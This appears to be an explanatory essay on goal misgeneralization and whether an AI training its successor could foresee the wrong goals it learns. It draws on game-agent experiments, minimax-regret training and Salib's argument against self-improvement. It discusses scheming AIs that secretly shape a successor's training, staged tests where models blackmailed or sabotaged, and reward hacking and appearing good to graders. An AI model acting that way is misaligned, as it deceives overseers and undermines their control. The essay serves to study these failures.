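# Can an AI's self-knowledge let it foresee how its successor's goals will go wrong?

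## Goal misgeneralization and the AI that trains its successor

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but is not the one its trainers intended. Researchers first showed it in agents that played simple video games. The agents learned the wrong goal even though all their feedback was correct, so AI safety researchers treat the problem as separate from the more familiar one of rewarding a machine for the wrong thing.

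Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, already use their models to write examples and grade answers for newer ones. In this section, the author is the AI that writes the training data and feedback, and the successor is the model that learns from them. An author may know things about its values and habits and the training that produced them. Some believe this knowledge would let it choose material that keeps its successor away from the wrong goal. Others believe the outcome depends on learning biases and later changes in circumstances that no author can inspect. The law professor Peter Salib has argued that an AI would face the same alignment problem with its successor that people face with AI.

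### The coin and the keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The researchers used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, collects a numerical reward and shifts toward whatever earned more of it. One of their tests used CoinRun, a platform game that generates its levels automatically. The player starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only source of reward. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agent still got through the levels capably, but it generally went straight past the coin to the end.

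They also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, and that doing so in more levels helped further. Even the agent trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin somewhat less often than a player that couldn't see it would have, so it had not ignored the coin altogether.

The agent could have learned either "run right" or "run to the wall" instead, since both fit the training levels equally well. To find out which, the team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to positions just in front of the wall. The same training run had therefore produced different wrong goals in two parts of the agent.

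Keys and Chests is a maze game in which the agent uses up one key to open each chest and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them could open nothing. Occasionally it fixed on the picture of its collected keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys are easier to learn from because they appear more often than opened chests. Unlike running right in the coin example, which only coincided with the reward, collecting keys was a means to it, and the agent kept collecting them after this had stopped being useful.

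### What counts as goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from game-playing agents to learning systems in general. Training selects a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by how well the model's behaviour scores on the training data. Two sets of parameters can both score well there but behave differently on inputs outside that data. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization when the model has the skills for the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour there fits some other task. They provisionally count a model as having a skill if a little tuning would bring it out. "Goal" here describes only behaviour and does not imply a desire or a stored representation of a target.

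Goal misgeneralization requires the agent to remain competent, which separates it from a plain loss of skill. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided every obstacle and followed that partner, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. The competent failure did more damage than getting stuck, because an agent that stood still would have scored around zero.

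A wrongly specified reward is a different fault, because the feedback itself favours the wrong thing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Langosco and colleagues tell the two faults apart by how a misbehaving system scores on its training reward. The score is high if the system is exploiting a bad reward, but low if it is pursuing a misgeneralized goal once circumstances change. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen at once, since a trainer can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize badly from the imperfect version.

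Langosco and colleagues also tried to make "pursues a goal" precise enough to compute. Take the path τ that a system traces through a test level, and ask how probable that path is under two rival descriptions. One description treats the system as an agent with some reward function R, and averages over all the reward functions it might have, each weighted by its prior probability:

P_agent(τ) = Σ_R P(τ | R) · P(R)

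The other treats it as a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it, and P_device(τ) averages over such rules in the same way. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and P_agent(τ) is on average larger than P_device(τ). In a small grid world, the researchers could compute both sums. Paths that headed efficiently for the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while paths that wandered at random until they reached a familiar route had a probability of 0.07.

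The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, as they concede, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never formally define "low reward". For language models the judgement remains informal and can be hard to make. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Perhaps it had trained mostly on innocent questions and had learned "be informative" when its makers meant "be informative unless that does harm". But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred such advice, in which case the reward was at fault.

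Researchers also designed most of these demonstrations to produce the failure, though nobody had planned the sphere-following agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues say many of their examples give little evidence of how likely the failure is in practice.

### Why training can settle on the wrong goal

The training signal is everything the successor learns from: examples, scores, preferences and written principles. In CoinRun, it consisted of the levels and the points. The points were all awarded correctly, but the levels left open whether the goal was to reach the coin or the right-hand end. "Run right" was therefore a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earned the same reward as the intended one during training. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing case, a situation in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization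 via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines distinguishing cases formally.

If no training cases distinguish between the possible goals, the training signal cannot determine which one the learner ends up with. Chance plays some part, for instance through the random numbers from which training starts, but the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, a learning process's tendency to settle on some of the rules that fit its data rather than others.

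It is hard to predict which feature of its training goal an agent will pursue in a new setting, even from experiments on similar agents. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually carried over more strongly than colour. Both teams used the same kind of image-processing network and the same learning algorithm, but the objects and other details differed, which was apparently enough to reverse the preference.

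A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use. Outside changes can cause one, but so can the system's own success. Shah and colleagues describe a grid game in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. The agent can also collect shields, and when a monster hits a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. Agents trained on 25-step games nearly always faced monsters, so they were right to collect shields. In 200-step games they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games, which were long enough to include some time without monsters, did not do this. The 25-step games did contain relevant evidence, since the agent earned points for apples and never for shields, but it was too weak to rule out the proxy goal of collecting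 shields.

### How one language model trains another

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Much of an author's influence comes at this stage.

Training usually starts from written principles. For *Open Character Training* (2025), researchers wrote them by hand, one document for each of 11 personas. Models can also help write them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what Anthropic's Claude models should be like, has mostly human authors but also lists "several Claude models" among them.

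Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how they produced example conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. They cut the constitution into sections and generated scenarios to go with them. Claude drafted the user's message, then reviewed and improved it. The model, temporarily instructed to follow the constitution, wrote a first answer. Finally, Claude reread the whole conversation beside the relevant section and rewrote the answer.

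The researchers fine-tuned a model on the results and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Leaving out the final rewrite raised the rate from 1% to 19%. A related comparison used about 10,000 transcripts in which the model simply declined temptations much like those in the test. Every transcript showed the right behaviour, yet the rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%. Someone who checks only that each training example is correct would therefore miss that examples showing the same behaviour can teach quite different things.

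An AI that writes training data can also supply scores. In Anthropic's older method, described in a post on its previous constitution, a model criticised and revised its own answers using the constitution's principles. Reinforcement learning followed, using AI feedback instead of human feedback to choose the more harmless answer. In its January 2026 post on the new constitution, Anthropic writes that Claude now produces several kinds of synthetic training data, including conversations and rankings of possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions. The post also warns readers to expect a gap between intention and reality.

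Fine-tuning then uses the material to change the successor's behaviour. With written examples, it adjusts the successor's parameters to make the author's answer more probable, given the question. With ranked pairs, it makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and with scores, it makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Open Character Training* combines two of these methods, using preference pairs first and then fine-tuning on introspective texts that a model generates. The procedure pushes the successor toward certain outputs on certain inputs without anyone writing a goal into it, and its goal is whatever fits the resulting behaviour.

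### Truth and caution

Suppose an AI values telling the truth and wants to pass this value on to its successor. It writes several thousand questions with answers, and the questions all happen to concern matters on which the evidence is mixed, such as whether a certain diet works or how a court will rule. The truthful answer to each question is therefore also a cautiously worded one. The AI then grades the successor's attempts correctly, so every rewarded answer is true.

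The successor might learn to say what is true, or it might equally learn to word things cautiously, since both earn full marks. A question with a settled, blunt answer could distinguish the two, such as whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia. The truthful answer is no, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. A successor that had learned caution might reply that some sources advise against it and that circumstances vary. It might say this even if it knows the chemistry, because its training never gave it a reason to put accuracy ahead of cautious wording.

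Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained language models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of them, always with the correct answer at option A. Every reward was accurate. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers spread over all four positions. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, while a version trained on shuffled options got 67% right. Some models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway.

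Several larger models in the same family kept high accuracy under the same signal, so a narrow signal does not make every model fail. Mishra and colleagues add that size alone does not determine which models fail. They made the confound as strong as they could, and one introduced by accident would probably be messier. In the truth-and-caution case, then, it is safe to claim only that the successor may learn caution.

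If the author had instead marked down blunt true answers because they sounded rash, the problem would be the reward itself. More varied questions would not help, and the author would have to correct its grades.

### What the author might know, and what it would have to foresee

Self-knowledge here means a model's accurate beliefs about its own values, behaviour or training, from any source, including what it has read about itself. Privileged access is the part of self-knowledge that an outsider with the same records would lack.

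An AI that trains its successor may know what it values. In the example, it knows that it cares about truth, and about caution only where the evidence calls for it, so it knows which of the two goals it means to pass on.

An AI can know its values without knowing how it behaves. The AI that writes its successor's training examples may be right about its values but unaware that it hedges nearly everything it writes, including settled matters. If it knew about this habit, it would have reason to suspect its own examples, because the habit will run through all of them.

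The AI may also know how it was trained. For example, it may know that its graders penalized confident errors much more heavily than vague answers. It could then guess that this is why it hedges, and that a similar learner would pick up the habit as easily. The guess about its successor becomes less reliable as the two learners become less similar. The developer's training records may well be a better source than the AI's own beliefs about its training.

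*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) includes some of this self-knowledge under "situational awareness", a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as which algorithms and data its developers probably used. The 2025 revision cites experiments in which models described behaviours they had learned in fine-tuning, although the data contained no descriptions of those behaviours. An AI's knowledge of its own values is the hardest kind to pin down. An AI that trains its successor is itself the product of a training signal, and its belief that it values truth may rest on situations in which valuing some proxy would have led to the same behaviour.

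In the demanding sense, foresight requires the AI to name the likely proxy before training starts, for example by predicting that its successor will learn from these data to hedge even on settled questions. A general warning that something might go wrong would not qualify, since it applies to every training run. Shah and colleagues say their account shows only that a learner could acquire more than one goal, not which one it will acquire. They hope that a better understanding of inductive biases might allow such predictions.

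Brown and Young have made a start on this on a small scale. Their method takes the sequence of goals on which an agent trained, simulates how a few hidden quantities would change along the way, and predicts which of two objects the agent will prefer in a maze unlike those it trained in. They report strong predictive accuracy across agents trained on many different sequences. But the objects vary only in colour and shape, and the researchers tuned the method's few settings on the observed behaviour of similar agents. An AI writing conversations to train its successor would have to consider far more possible proxies. Even explaining a failure afterwards is hard. When Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues had three plausible explanations, and needed a series of training experiments before they could attribute the behaviour mainly to gaps in the safety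 training.

A more modest version requires only that the author choose signals that exclude the proxy, even if it can't name the proxy. Training with displaced coins counts against both "run right" and "run to the wall", even if the designer thought of neither. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take a similar approach. They assume no advance knowledge of the proxy and use an automatic search to find the situations in which the learner falls furthest short of the best possible result. They do assume that the trainer can reach cases that distinguish the goal from the proxy before deployment, and can reward the right behaviour there. For the truth-telling author, that means writing questions with blunt true answers and grading those answers as right, which a habitual hedger might fail to do.

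How many such questions it would need is uncertain. In CoinRun, two percent was enough to make a large difference. But in a maze where Langosco and colleagues varied the reward's position within one corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region of possible positions was quite large. Ruling out one proxy also doesn't rule out the others. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variety, including features of the world that stayed fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic. Questions about bleach and ammonia would count against caution, but they fit "repeat what most textbooks print" as well as "tell the truth". To separate those two, the author would need to know of questions that the textbooks get wrong.

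## The case that knowing its own values helps an AI choose the training signal

Optimism about self-knowledge starts from the idea that an AI may recognise a wrong answer even if it cannot list every way its successor might go wrong. The AI could use its own values to grade unusual cases, and its existence is evidence that some course of training leads to those values. It might also understand a successor's internal workings more easily than people can, and it can write down the reasons for its judgements and train the successor on those too. Each of these arguments could hold even if the others fail, and they need quite different amounts of self-knowledge.

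### Grading unusual cases

If the cheese is in the top left corner of nearly every training maze, a mouse could learn to go to the corner and score almost as well as one that learned to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues developed a general theory of such situations. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, a level θ is one maze, and V^R(π; θ) is the policy's average score on that level when the goal R determines the points. A level does not distinguish the true goal from a proxy if every policy that is best for the proxy there is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible score on the true goal. They write "some" rather than "every" because a mouse heading for the corner may happen to pass the cheese on its way.

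They call the dangerous situation a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. A fraction α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, as is a larger fraction β of the levels met in use. The remaining levels in both sets do not distinguish the goals at all. The problem is worst when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Rare distinguishing cases put little pressure on a learner to drop the proxy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and following the proxy loses the full point (C = 1) on every distinguishing case and nothing elsewhere. The average training loss, αC, is then 0.001 if one training case in a thousand is distinguishing and 0.2 if one in five is. Training always stops short of the best possible average score. If it stops within 0.01 of that average, a learner can keep the proxy with a loss of 0.001 but not with a loss of 0.2. Also, at one in a thousand, about nine in ten batches of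 100 cases contain no distinguishing case. But if nine in ten of the cases met in use are distinguishing, the successor that lost an average of 0.001 in training loses an average of 0.9 in use.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. If training may end with any policy within ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, then at least one of those policies pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short in deployment. They prove only that such a policy exists, and their model leaves out inductive bias.

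Their remedy is to make the rare cases common. The regret of a policy on a level is how far it falls short of the best that any policy could do there:

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

A corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that searches for high-regret levels and adds them to the training set will therefore fill it with mazes where the cheese is outside the corner. As their share α rises, the average loss rises from its initial 0.001 until the learner has to change. Searching for low scores would work less well, because the search could settle on mazes where walls seal off the cheese and every policy scores zero. Regret is also zero in those mazes, and the researchers' searches quickly dropped them.

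Ideally, this training minimises the policy's regret on the worst possible mix of levels. A policy within ε of that ideal is guaranteed to score within ε of the best possible in use, whatever mix of levels it meets. This is because a policy that can see which level it is on could in principle behave perfectly on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix, including the one it meets in use. The guarantee covers only levels that the search can draw on, and it weakens to the extent that the search fails to find the worst ones.

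The researchers then tried real searches in three small maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish, which they made conspicuous by encoding it six times in the mouse's observations. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried 0% and 100%.

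When levels came at random from a fixed mix, as in ordinary training, the mouse pursued the proxy in the corner and keys games until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The share needed differed tenfold between games that look much alike, so an author couldn't safely assume that the 2% that worked in CoinRun would be enough in its own data.

The searches mostly did better. One stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and replayed them. Another also made small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner game, every version was robust once 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some were robust with fewer. The strongest version edited levels and used exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze with a path-finding algorithm. It stayed robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.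 When the mix contained no distinguishing levels, a search that could only replay levels could not find any. An editing search could still prevent the failure if its edits could create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese.

The method failed in Keys and Chests when the editing search had to estimate regret from experience. It treated the highest score the mouse had achieved on a level as the best possible score. In levels with few chests, the mouse rarely scored well by luck, so the estimate was too low, and levels where the mouse was doing badly looked like levels where nothing better was possible. Because the editing search was more flexible than the simple replaying search, these estimates misled it more, and it did worse than drawing levels at random.

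An AI that writes training data could run the same loop with questions in place of mazes. It would write a varied set of questions and give them to a candidate, a trial version of the successor trained only for testing. It would then compare each answer with the best one it can find and write more questions like those with the widest gap. In the truth-and-caution example, the AI only has to see that "some sources advise against it" is a poor answer to a question about mixing bleach and ammonia. It doesn't have to work out that its successor is learning to hedge. So the method needs a correct judge of the goal but no forecast of the proxy. An AI with the right values can be that judge, and developers can consult it far more often than they could a person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that more capable systems should be better at finding revealing situations, so this kind of help should improve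 as the learners do.

The judge is the obvious weak point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that rewards may in practice be wrong in exactly the cases that distinguish one goal from another. If the AI acting as judge hedges by habit, it would give the hedged answer full marks and estimate the regret as zero, so the search would move on to other questions. The Keys and Chests search failed in much the same way, because it treated the best result it had seen as the best possible one.

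The successor might also learn to look good to its grader. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online essay, considers whether AI systems could align their own successors. A commenter on the essay recalls a simulated robot hand that learned to appear to be holding a ball, because the people grading it couldn't tell the difference. The commenter asks readers to imagine an AI doing the same with arguments about whether a safety plan will work.

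An AI choosing the training signal doesn't have to rely on its own taste alone. The essay suggests that AI systems could collect hard forecasting questions from the historical record. They would know how things turned out and the model in training would not, so a weaker system could grade a stronger one. Several copies could also work together to score a single answer. Such checks would help a lot with truth and caution, since the AI can look up the answer to a settled question. Most questions of value can't be checked this way. No archive records whether a reply to a grieving user was kind or merely soothing, so the AI would have only its own judgement to go on.

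This argument requires less self-knowledge than it seems to. An AI acting as a judge can apply its values without being able to describe them, much as a native speaker can reject a bad sentence without knowing the rule it breaks. Self-knowledge helps when the AI's judgement is flawed. An AI that knows it hedges has a reason to get outside answers to settled questions, while one that doesn't know this will trust its own grades.

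### A recipe that has worked once

Developers try to give an AI values that, as far as anyone can verify, no AI has yet had. An AI that wants to pass on its own values has an advantage, because at least one course of training has already produced them.

This argument came up in a dispute about AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take power. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes paying such AIs to cooperate and argues that their other options are poor. One option is to influence the next model's training so that the successor shares the AI's aims. The paper gives two reasons to doubt that this would generally work. The developer failed to align the AI, so it is unclear why the AI would manage to align its successor, particularly if it has to work in secret with less feedback. The AI may also have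 had little time to reflect on its values, and so might not know what to aim for.

A commenter on the forum version of *Making deals with early schemers* disagreed, loosely crediting another forum user for the idea. The commenter wrote that the first AI is itself one successful example of machine learning producing an agent with its particular goals. That should make the next AI a good deal more likely to have those goals, relative to human goals.

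Another run of the same training recipe is more likely to produce an AI's own goal than any other particular goal, but how much more likely depends on how repeatable training is. Suppose a recipe could lead to any of a million goals, and it is equally likely that every run produces the same goal or that each run produces one at random. An AI that finds itself with some goal learns nothing about which is true, since that goal had a one-in-a-million chance either way. Even so, the chance that another run produces the same goal is now slightly over one half, while the chance of any other particular goal is one in two million. Nearly all of that half comes from the starting assumption that training has an even chance of being repeatable. A single run can't test that assumption, so the argument is only as strong as the reasons for believing it.

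One of the post's writers accepted the comment as a reason to think that successors might have similar goals by default, but denied that it shows an AI has any special ability to align its successor with a goal of its choosing. Similarity by default might be enough for an author that wants only to hand on its values. It doesn't help an author that wants to hand on its values without its faults, because the same recipe produced both its regard for truth and its hedging. And if the author is wrong that it values truth, repeating the recipe would reproduce whatever it really values.

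Another commenter thought the inference would hold only for some goals. An AI that wanted to conquer the universe so that it could answer lots of queries correctly would probably expect the next model to share its goal, but an AI that wanted every chimpanzee to have six fingers on the right hand and four on the left probably wouldn't. The first goal looks like a result of what developers reward, while the second looks like an accident of one training run. Truthfulness seems closer to the first, since developers deliberately try to teach it.

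Redwood's writers think selfish preferences almost rule out shared goals, because a successor that wants pleasant inputs wants them for itself, not for its predecessor. They also expect many misaligned AIs to be unsure what they would value on reflection, and so less sure that other AIs will agree with them. A reader of the Redwood Research blog objected that an AI could instead expect different AIs' values to converge on reflection, as some people expect of human values.

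The main difficulty is that the author doesn't know which part of the training recipe mattered. A new model is usually larger than the last, learns from newer text and goes through different exercises, and any of these changes might be the one that matters. The people in the same discussion who wanted to stop AIs from inheriting goals didn't know either. One suggested deliberately changing the training data and its order between generations, so that successive misaligned AIs would be less likely to share aims. When someone asked how, another commenter proposed varying every free choice in training a model on a constitution, including regenerating all the data and using a different random seed everywhere. A more expensive version would switch to a structurally different method, perhaps from another company. The same commenter warned that even the milder version might increase the risk overall,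 because it would force changes that developers had not adapted to.

One commenter also suggested that an AI might pick up its goals from whichever training environment comes first, so shuffling the order would make a difference, but admitted to not having thought through whether this would work. Another replied that changing the random seed probably does this already. The discussion then turned to experiments to find which features of the data shape an AI's values. An AI hoping to preserve its values in a successor would also want to know these features, so that it could keep them constant rather than vary them as the commenters wanted.

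An AI designing its successor's training can copy parts of its own training without understanding them. If it keeps the old principles, example conversations and order of training wherever it can, it does not need to know which of them produced its values. This is sensible, but it relies more on the developer's records than on the AI's beliefs about itself. A training recipe consists of data, settings and random seeds, and a person with the files could follow it as well as the AI could. Self-knowledge would help mainly in deciding whether the values are worth repeating. Copying is also impossible wherever the successor has to differ from the AI, and small steps between generations would reduce those differences without removing them.

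### Reading the successor from the inside

A successor may behave correctly while pursuing a proxy, in which case its behaviour doesn't reveal the problem. Langosco and colleagues could learn something from the critic inside their CoinRun agent, but language models are much harder to interpret because every word they process produces a pattern of unlabelled numbers across thousands of units.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of superintelligent AI, suggests in passing that AI systems might find an AI mind easier to interpret than humans do, because they might "think" in the same language. The essay offers no experiment to support this, but the idea has some merit. An AI and its successor often have similar networks and learn from much of the same text. Researchers have even seen traits pass between closely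 related models through data that look unrelated to those traits, which would be odd if the models had little in common inside.

If the suggestion is right, an AI choosing the training signal might be able to tell from the patterns in a candidate whether it hedged an answer because it judged the evidence to be mixed or because hedging sounds careful. The AI could then catch the proxy while every answer was still correct, before anyone thought of asking about bleach.

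Having the same kind of mind as another model doesn't by itself let an AI read that model's mind. People have similar brains, but they can't tell what someone is thinking by looking at a brain scan. A language model ordinarily takes in text, so it would need tools to turn another model's internal numbers into something it can use, and those tools might help a human researcher just as much.

An author's self-knowledge may also be too narrow to help with new problems. A commenter on the essay notes that some people think they have stopped language models from making up answers by tracking whether the model thinks it knows what it is talking about. The commenter agrees that an overseer with this protection is better than one without it, but doubts that it would be meaningfully better at dealing with the next problem, such as models flattering their users. Similarly, an author that had learned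 to recognise one internal signal would find the proxies that show up in that signal but could miss the rest. The author and its successor might also share a fault, so a pattern that produces needless hedging in the successor could look normal to the author.

Similarity could still help in a cruder way. The AI author could run the same question through itself and the candidate, and note where their internal patterns differ. Even without understanding a difference, it could use it as a hint about where to aim new questions, then check the hint against the marks on those questions. Researchers could also test the underlying claim by training small models with known proxies and giving the same tools to people, an unrelated AI and an AI of the same family. If the AI of the same family found the proxies most often, that would be much stronger evidence than the analogy with a shared language.

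For this, the AI needs to know its own values only well enough to tell which differences should worry it. The help comes from its resemblance to its successor, which is likely to shrink as the successor's design and abilities move away from its own.

### Training on reasons

An author that can say why it gives an answer can include the explanation in the training data. In the truth-and-caution example, suppose the author adds a sentence to each cautious answer saying that it is hedging because the studies disagree and would speak plainly if they agreed. A successor that had learned only to sound cautious would have no particular reason to produce that sentence, and fine-tuning would push it toward parameters that make the sentence more probable. The explanations therefore provide some evidence favouring truth over caution, and the author can use the same questions as before instead of having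 to find an unusual situation.

For this to work, the successor has to connect the explanation with its own behaviour. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a reason to expect that it might. Researchers have trained models to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, and the models then also followed programming instructions and instructions in other languages. The piece argues that the model already has the concept of following instructions from its earlier training on text, so it takes little data to bring the behaviour out. If the same is true of telling the truth, a stated reason can point the successor to a concept it already has, whereas an example alone leaves it to guess which concept is meant.

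Kutasov and colleagues found that training on transcripts that showed only the right behaviour cut misbehaviour in their staged scenarios by about a third, while transcripts that also included the model's ethical reasoning cut it by more than four fifths.

Those transcripts closely resembled the test, so they provide little evidence about new situations. The conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma provide better evidence, because in the test the model itself faces the temptation. Training on these conversations almost eliminated the misbehaviour, so something in them evidently carried over from giving advice to acting.

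A successor might learn to recite reasons without acting on them. Some of the models that Mishra and colleagues trained did much the same in mathematics, so a model can give a sound explanation alongside a choice unrelated to it. The author's explanations might also be wrong. An author that hedges by habit could sincerely write "because the evidence is mixed" under its answer about bleach and ammonia. It would then teach its successor a falsehood about chemistry as well as a bad habit, and the explanation would make the hedge look justified.

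Kutasov and colleagues partly answer the worry about recitation, because they measured what the model did in the scenarios, not how well it explained itself. If the training had taught only recitation, the rate of blackmail and sabotage should have stayed about the same. But their evidence comes from one company's models and three staged scenarios, and a model that reasons well about blackmail may not reason well about subtler choices, such as how bluntly to word a medical answer.

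The results are weaker evidence that the reasons have to come from self-knowledge. Claude had access to the constitution when it rewrote the answers about ethical dilemmas, so the improvement could have come from good reasons that a person had already written. An author's self-knowledge would matter most for reasons that appear in no such document. For example, an author that knew how its own training had taught it to hedge could add a note to its plain answer about bleach, explaining that models trained the same way tend to hedge here and that the chemistry gives them no reason to.

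## The case that no author can foresee what a successor will learn

The case against the arguments from self-knowledge is that they cover only what an author puts into the training signal, not what the successor learns from it. The successor is a separate learner, usually built to be more capable than its author, and its own learning process fills any gaps the signal leaves. Salib makes this argument from the position of an AI deciding whether to build a better AI. A more general argument starts from inductive bias, and researchers have begun to measure how much that bias matters by repeating the same training with different random numbers.

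### Bending and casting

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because an improved AI would threaten its original for the same reasons that it would threaten people. Writers on AI risk often assume that such AIs would improve themselves, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib's argument depends on the claim that an AI could not count on a more capable successor to share its goals. He allows readers to take his talk of an AI's fears and reasons as metaphor.

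An AI seems at first to have an advantage over people here. Human goals are complicated and vague, and people don't fully know their own. An AI's objective function, the formula that scored it during training, is code, so the AI could copy it exactly into its successor.

Salib's example is an AI whose objective function counts paper clips. If the function gives credit only for the clips that a system makes itself, even a successor with an exact copy of it gains by eliminating its maker as a rival for resources. Salib therefore assumes the AI has a stronger method, in which a single running instance of the function always gives both systems the same score.

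Salib argues that this still fails because the AI may not value what its objective function measures. In training, the function rewarded anything that went along with making paper clips, such as bending metal into the right shape. The AI may have come to value bending metal, which is a different goal because some paper clips are plastic. Salib compares natural selection, which favoured leaving descendants but produced people who value food and sex. Learning about natural selection has not changed their priorities. He asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving in return for a guarantee that their descendants would be 20 percent more fertile.

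Suppose the AI trains a successor with the same objective function. The successor is only worth having if it finds better ways to score, so the AI has to leave it free to try strategies that the AI never used. It might discover a very efficient way of casting metal paper clips, collect large rewards for doing so and learn to value casting above everything else. This successor scores better on the objective function, but the AI values bending and would see it as a dangerous failure. Salib concludes that the AI would have done better not to build it.

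The AI might try to give its successor its actual goal, which is bending. But unlike an objective function, which is easy to find, understand and connect to a new system, a learned goal is scattered over billions of parameters that nobody, including the AI, can interpret. To pass the goal on directly, the AI would first have to learn to interpret those parameters, which is also one of the main obstacles for people trying to align AI. Salib therefore judges that aligning one AI with another is roughly as hard as aligning an AI with people. In a footnote, he limits the point about scattered goals to current methods of machine learning.

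Running exact copies would avoid new training. Salib accepts that copies would have identical goals, but argues that they would be competitors if the goal refers to the AI itself, such as "maximize the metal that I bend". He expects learned goals to take this form, because a learner would learn very little from a reward given whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip. One reader suggested that the AI could delete its copies after each task and forbid copies of copies, which would keep them from drifting far. That would probably let the AI get more done, but it wouldn't produce a successor with abilities the AI lacks.

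### Is the wrong goal the default?

Salib thinks highly capable agents trained on rewards will misgeneralize by default. He gives three reasons, drawing partly on Ngo and colleagues, and some apply better than others to a language model that learns from another language model.

One reason is that many other goals correlate with any intended goal during training, so an untrained agent's first rewards very probably come from pursuing one of the others. The reward strengthens that pursuit, and getting better at the wrong goal may then always be easier than starting again with the right one. Brown and Young found something similar when they trained agents in mazes to fetch one coloured shape and then another. The agents went on valuing features of the first shape even when the second stage never rewarded those features. If the two shapes shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and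 learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. However, the researchers could predict the agents' preferences nearly as well when their predictor ignored the order of training, so early habits explained only a small part of those preferences.

Salib's next reason is that capable agents make plans, and it is very hard to plan around an abstract goal. A person can decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food, but not by thinking about the expected number of their descendants. An agent that happens to adopt a more concrete goal early in training therefore has an advantage. How much this matters depends on the intended goal. Truthfulness is much easier to act on than genetic fitness, because a model can often immediately compare an answer with what it knows. An author can also state its goal in words that the successor already understands, whereas our ancestors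 were never told what they were being selected for. Salib's worry seems better founded for a goal like the user's long-term good, because "leave the user satisfied" is much easier to act on.

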